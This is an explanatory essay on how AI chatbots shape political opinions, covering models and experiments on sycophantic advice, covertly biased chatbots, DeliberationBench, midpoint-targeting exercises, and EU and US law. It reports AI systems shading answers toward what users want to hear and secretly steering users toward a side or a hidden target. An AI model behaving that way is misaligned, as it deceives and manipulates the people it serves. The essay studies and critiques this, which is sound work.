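In a hypothetical example, an AI estimates the risk of fraud in voting by mail at 60 on a 100-point scale, but shifts its answer 15 points toward what each person hopes to hear. It tells a supporter of voting by mail 45 and an opponent 75. If both accept the answer they get as fact, they end up 30 points apart, when they would have agreed if the AI had given both its actual estimate.

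People who expect the shading can correct for it. If the supporter adds 15 points and the opponent subtracts 15, they agree again. In Egorov and Sonin's model, they still learn less than they would from a candid adviser, because the AI's answers also depend less on the facts. Some of Conlon and Schwardmann's results fit this account. People who used AI at least weekly, and so had more chance to get used to its flattery, moved closer together than people who used it less.

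The model's most surprising result is that the AI's distortion of its advice matters most when a person's wishes and beliefs conflict, as for someone who wants voting by mail to be safe but suspects that it isn't. The AI has relatively little reason to distort its advice to someone who already believes what they would like to be true, although many people worry about echo chambers that confirm such beliefs. In *Will Talking Politics with AI Unite or Divide Us?* (2026), an article about the research, Egorov adds that people whose wishes and beliefs conflict are probably the most likely to ask an AI.

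This is awkward for open-mindedness exercises, because a successful one may leave people torn. The woman in the voting-by-mail example still supports it but has become less sure about privacy. If she later asks her usual chatbot whether she should worry, the model predicts that the chatbot will lean toward reassuring her. The model also predicts that better-informed people get more candid advice. An organizer could therefore help by giving participants good sources for both sides' claims before they leave.

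All of this is theory, but Egorov and Sonin suggest testing it on real chatbots by varying a user's stated wishes and beliefs separately and comparing the answers.

### A chatbot that takes a side in secret

A chatbot can also mislead people by pushing them toward its own side, regardless of what they want to hear. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues secretly assigned about 300 Democrats and Republicans to a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot. Participants first discussed obscure topics such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. They then imagined they were mayors dividing spare money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans.

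The chatbots moved supporters of both parties. After talking with the conservative chatbot, Democrats cut education's share of the money by 5.7 percentage points on average and gave veterans 5.5 points more. After talking with the liberal one, Republicans gave education 5.0 points more and public safety 6.6 points less. The effect on opinions was less consistent, because the liberal chatbot did not raise support for causes that liberals usually favor. Even the neutral chatbot moved people toward those causes, which may have left little room for the liberal one to increase support further.

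In Fisher and colleagues' study, about two thirds of the people who talked with a biased chatbot recognized its bias, but the researchers found no sign that this protected them. DiGiuseppe and Robison, however, made ChatGPT less persuasive by warning participants before the conversation that it might favor the other party. Fisher and colleagues' participants had to notice the bias themselves, and the study was smaller, so it could easily have missed a modest protective effect. Telling people in advance which side the chatbot will take therefore seems safer than relying on them to notice.

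A small bias could matter if millions of people used the same chatbot. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven recent models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Checking a chatbot's claims is also essential, because people don't reliably discount false ones. According to AEI, a chatbot in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments could persuade people with a dense series of factual claims whether or not the claims were accurate.

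A chatbot can steer people without anyone intending it. APARC, Stanford's Asia-Pacific research center, describes an experiment during Japan's general election in February 2026. Researchers gave five AI models profiles of imaginary voters and asked which party each voter should support. The models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party to voters with left-leaning positions. The researchers attribute this to the information the models could find online. If the chatbot in an exercise searches the web for its arguments, the exercise could acquire a similar slant without its designer noticing.

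### The trouble with the midpoint

Walter's chatbots had the more benign purpose of reducing polarization by moving people to the middle of a scale. This treats the middle as the right answer, but the middle depends on the question's wording. In the Ukraine experiment, it meant keeping US support at its current level. If Congress had doubled aid the week before, the chatbot would have argued for the doubled amount, even though the case for helping Ukraine had not changed.

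A chatbot designed to move people toward a midpoint also gives different people different halves of the evidence, as the Ukraine chatbot did with its figures on US aid. Each person would have decided better with both figures.

Hiding the target, as Walter's human persuaders had to do, makes this worse. People who know that an adviser has a goal can take it into account. If they only find out afterwards, they may feel tricked even if every fact was correct.

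One way to judge an exercise is to ask whether it would still work if the organizer published the chatbot's instructions beforehand. It would if the instructions were "Argue the other side as well as you honestly can, and concede good points," but probably not if they were "Move this person to 4 on a seven-point scale and don't tell them." Being open may make an exercise only slightly less effective, since the chatbot in Velez and colleagues' experiment argued openly against people's positions and still changed their views.

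A designer can avoid the problem by giving the chatbot a side to argue instead of a conclusion the person should reach. The organizer would then judge the exercise by whether participants better understand their opponents' reasons, and let participants decide whether to change their minds.

### DeliberationBench, a test of good influence

A chatbot that changes people's views doesn't necessarily harm them. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes an experiment in which people who researched political issues with a chatbot learned as much as those who searched with Google. But it is hard to tell good influence from bad without first deciding which opinions are correct.

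In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose comparing chatbots with Deliberative Polls, because people who disagree about a policy may still accept a balanced discussion as a fair way to form an opinion about it. They argue that if a chatbot moves opinions in the same direction as a Deliberative Poll did, that is initial evidence that its influence is acceptable.

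They tested the idea on 4,088 Americans, using 65 policy proposals on 12 topics, taken from four polls held between 2019 and 2023. Six topics were about US politics, such as taxes, benefits and voting rules, and six were about how chatbots should behave. Three quarters of the participants were assigned to discuss a topic with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. The rest chatted about travel. The models had instructions to discuss the proposals, not to persuade anyone.

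Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support in the chats, both on US politics (p = 0.02) and on AI (p = 0.01). The travel chats showed no such pattern, so discussing the topic must have mattered. The six models had similar effects on people's opinions, though participants enjoyed some much more than others.

However, the chats did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together. The average gap between the parties had shrunk by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale in the polls, but barely changed in the chats (+0.03). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have been more likely than fellow citizens with opposing views to tell people what they wanted to hear, but they did not test this. If they are right, a chatbot instructed to disagree might come closer to the polls' result.

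The match with the polls makes it less likely that the models were pushing opinions in arbitrary directions or toward one company's politics. It doesn't show that the models changed people's minds honestly, because a chatbot that invented statistics could move people in the same direction as a well-run poll. The polls are also an imperfect standard because someone has to choose the briefing materials, as Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge. A chatbot with newer information might be right to move people the other way.

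For these reasons, the researchers don't want developers to train models to match the polls. They recommend investigating large differences case by case, and they find differences that benefit the company that made the model especially worrying. An organizer could use the method to check an exercise, but only on topics that have had a recent Deliberative Poll. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration, for instance, because too much had changed since the last poll on it.

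### When polarization is justified

Reducing polarization can be wrong if one side denies other people equal rights. In the 1950s, the main US parties were less polarized than they are today, partly because neither was united against racial segregation. The civil rights movement sharpened the conflict over segregation. A chatbot that moved everyone to the midpoint would have led the movement's supporters to accept some segregation.

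An exercise can also demand more from some people than from others. When a gay man and an opponent of same-sex marriage are asked to consider each other's reasons, both get the same instruction, but only the gay man has to treat his own rights, and perhaps his own marriage, as open to debate.

Defenders can reply that people can become less hostile without giving up their positions. Wang and colleagues found some evidence of this in millions of comments posted on Reddit's largest political forum before and after the release of ChatGPT. After the release, liberals' comments became more liberal and conservatives' more conservative, but comments overall became less toxic and hostile. The researchers can't be certain which comments people wrote with AI, and other changes may have contributed, but the results show that a debate can become more civil while the two sides move further apart. A supporter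 of civil rights could likewise understand a segregationist's reasons, treat him politely and still work to defeat him.

One weakness of this reply is that anger can motivate people to oppose an injustice, so someone who no longer feels angry might stop going to protests. But movements also need to win people over, and opponents are easier to persuade when a movement knows what they actually believe.

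Organizers would have trouble leaving out questions about whether a group should have equal rights, because people disagree about which questions those are. Many opponents of abortion think it violates a fetus's right to life, while many supporters of legal abortion think a ban violates a woman's right to control her body. Excluding every issue that someone describes in terms of rights would exclude many of the most divisive issues.

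The objection is therefore most serious for exercises that aim at the midpoint or that people can't refuse. It is weaker against a voluntary exercise that presents an opposing case and lets people reject it. Participants should still be able to skip a topic without giving a reason, so that nobody has to defend their own rights to a machine in order to take part.

### Who could run it?

A government could offer the exercise to everyone, but it would then be trying to influence how citizens think about its critics. *Polarization by Design* (2025) uses a mathematical model to examine what political elites might do once AI makes persuasion cheap. In the model, a single elite that needs majority support tends to push public opinion toward greater polarization. This result is a reason not to give one governing party control over the chatbot's instructions, although the model isn't about open-mindedness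 exercises.

Political pressure on AI companies adds to the problem. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* notes that chatbots have historically leaned liberal and warns that making them more conservative to please officials would also undermine trust. If people thought a government exercise leaned either way, it could lose half its audience.

Schools and colleges already teach students to argue, and teachers can correct a chatbot's mistakes in class. But because teachers grade them, students may not feel free to refuse the exercise. A teacher could offer an equivalent assignment without AI and not use the transcripts in grading.

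AI companies can reach the most people, but they profit when users are satisfied, which gives them a reason to soften the opposing case. They also have political interests, such as how governments regulate AI. Charities don't have to please customers or win elections, but their donors may have political aims, and few charities could reach millions of people without help from a school or a company.

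Dividing the work among separate groups would reduce these problems. A charity could write the exercise, supporters of each side could check that the chatbot presents their views fairly, and outside researchers could publish the results. Schools, libraries or companies could then offer the exercise without controlling its arguments.

### Consent, disclosure and the law

People can consent to an exercise only if they know what it is for. Before they start, the organizer should tell them that they will be arguing with an AI, which side it will take and why, who chose its instructions, and who is paying. They should also know that the conversation might change their views, that they can stop at any time, and what will happen to the transcript.

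Researchers sometimes hide their aims until the end, as Zhu and colleagues did. A public program has much less justification for doing this, because its main purpose is to help participants, not to measure them.

Hewitt and colleagues point to Article 5 of the EU's AI Act and the US executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" as legal texts on AI influence. The table lists other rules that could apply to an exercise.

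| Law | What it says | What it would mean for an exercise |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Bans manipulative or deceptive AI techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm | Open argument should be allowed. Hidden steering is riskier, but a regulator would also have to show significant harm |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Requires providers to make sure people know they are interacting with an AI, unless it is obvious | The chatbot can't pose as a human opponent |
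| EU General Data Protection Regulation, Article 9 | Bans processing data that reveals political opinions unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent | Organizers would usually need explicit consent to store or analyze conversations |
| US executive order on "woke AI", July 2025 | Tells federal agencies to buy language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and tells developers not to build in partisan judgments unless users ask for them or can readily see them | An agency could probably use a chatbot that argues a side if it disclosed the assignment |
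| US Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment | In programs funded by the Department of Education, bars schools from requiring students to reveal their political beliefs in a survey, analysis or evaluation without consent, which a parent must give if the student is a minor | A school may need parents' consent for the questionnaires, and possibly for the conversation |

The American executive order covers only what federal agencies buy, so it would not directly stop a private college or a charity from running a biased exercise.

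The European rules apply more widely, but Article 50 only requires that people be told they are talking to an AI, not what the AI is trying to achieve. A chatbot could introduce itself as an AI and then quietly move everyone toward the midpoint. Unless this caused significant harm, Article 5 would probably not forbid it either, so the organizer would largely decide whether to disclose the aim.
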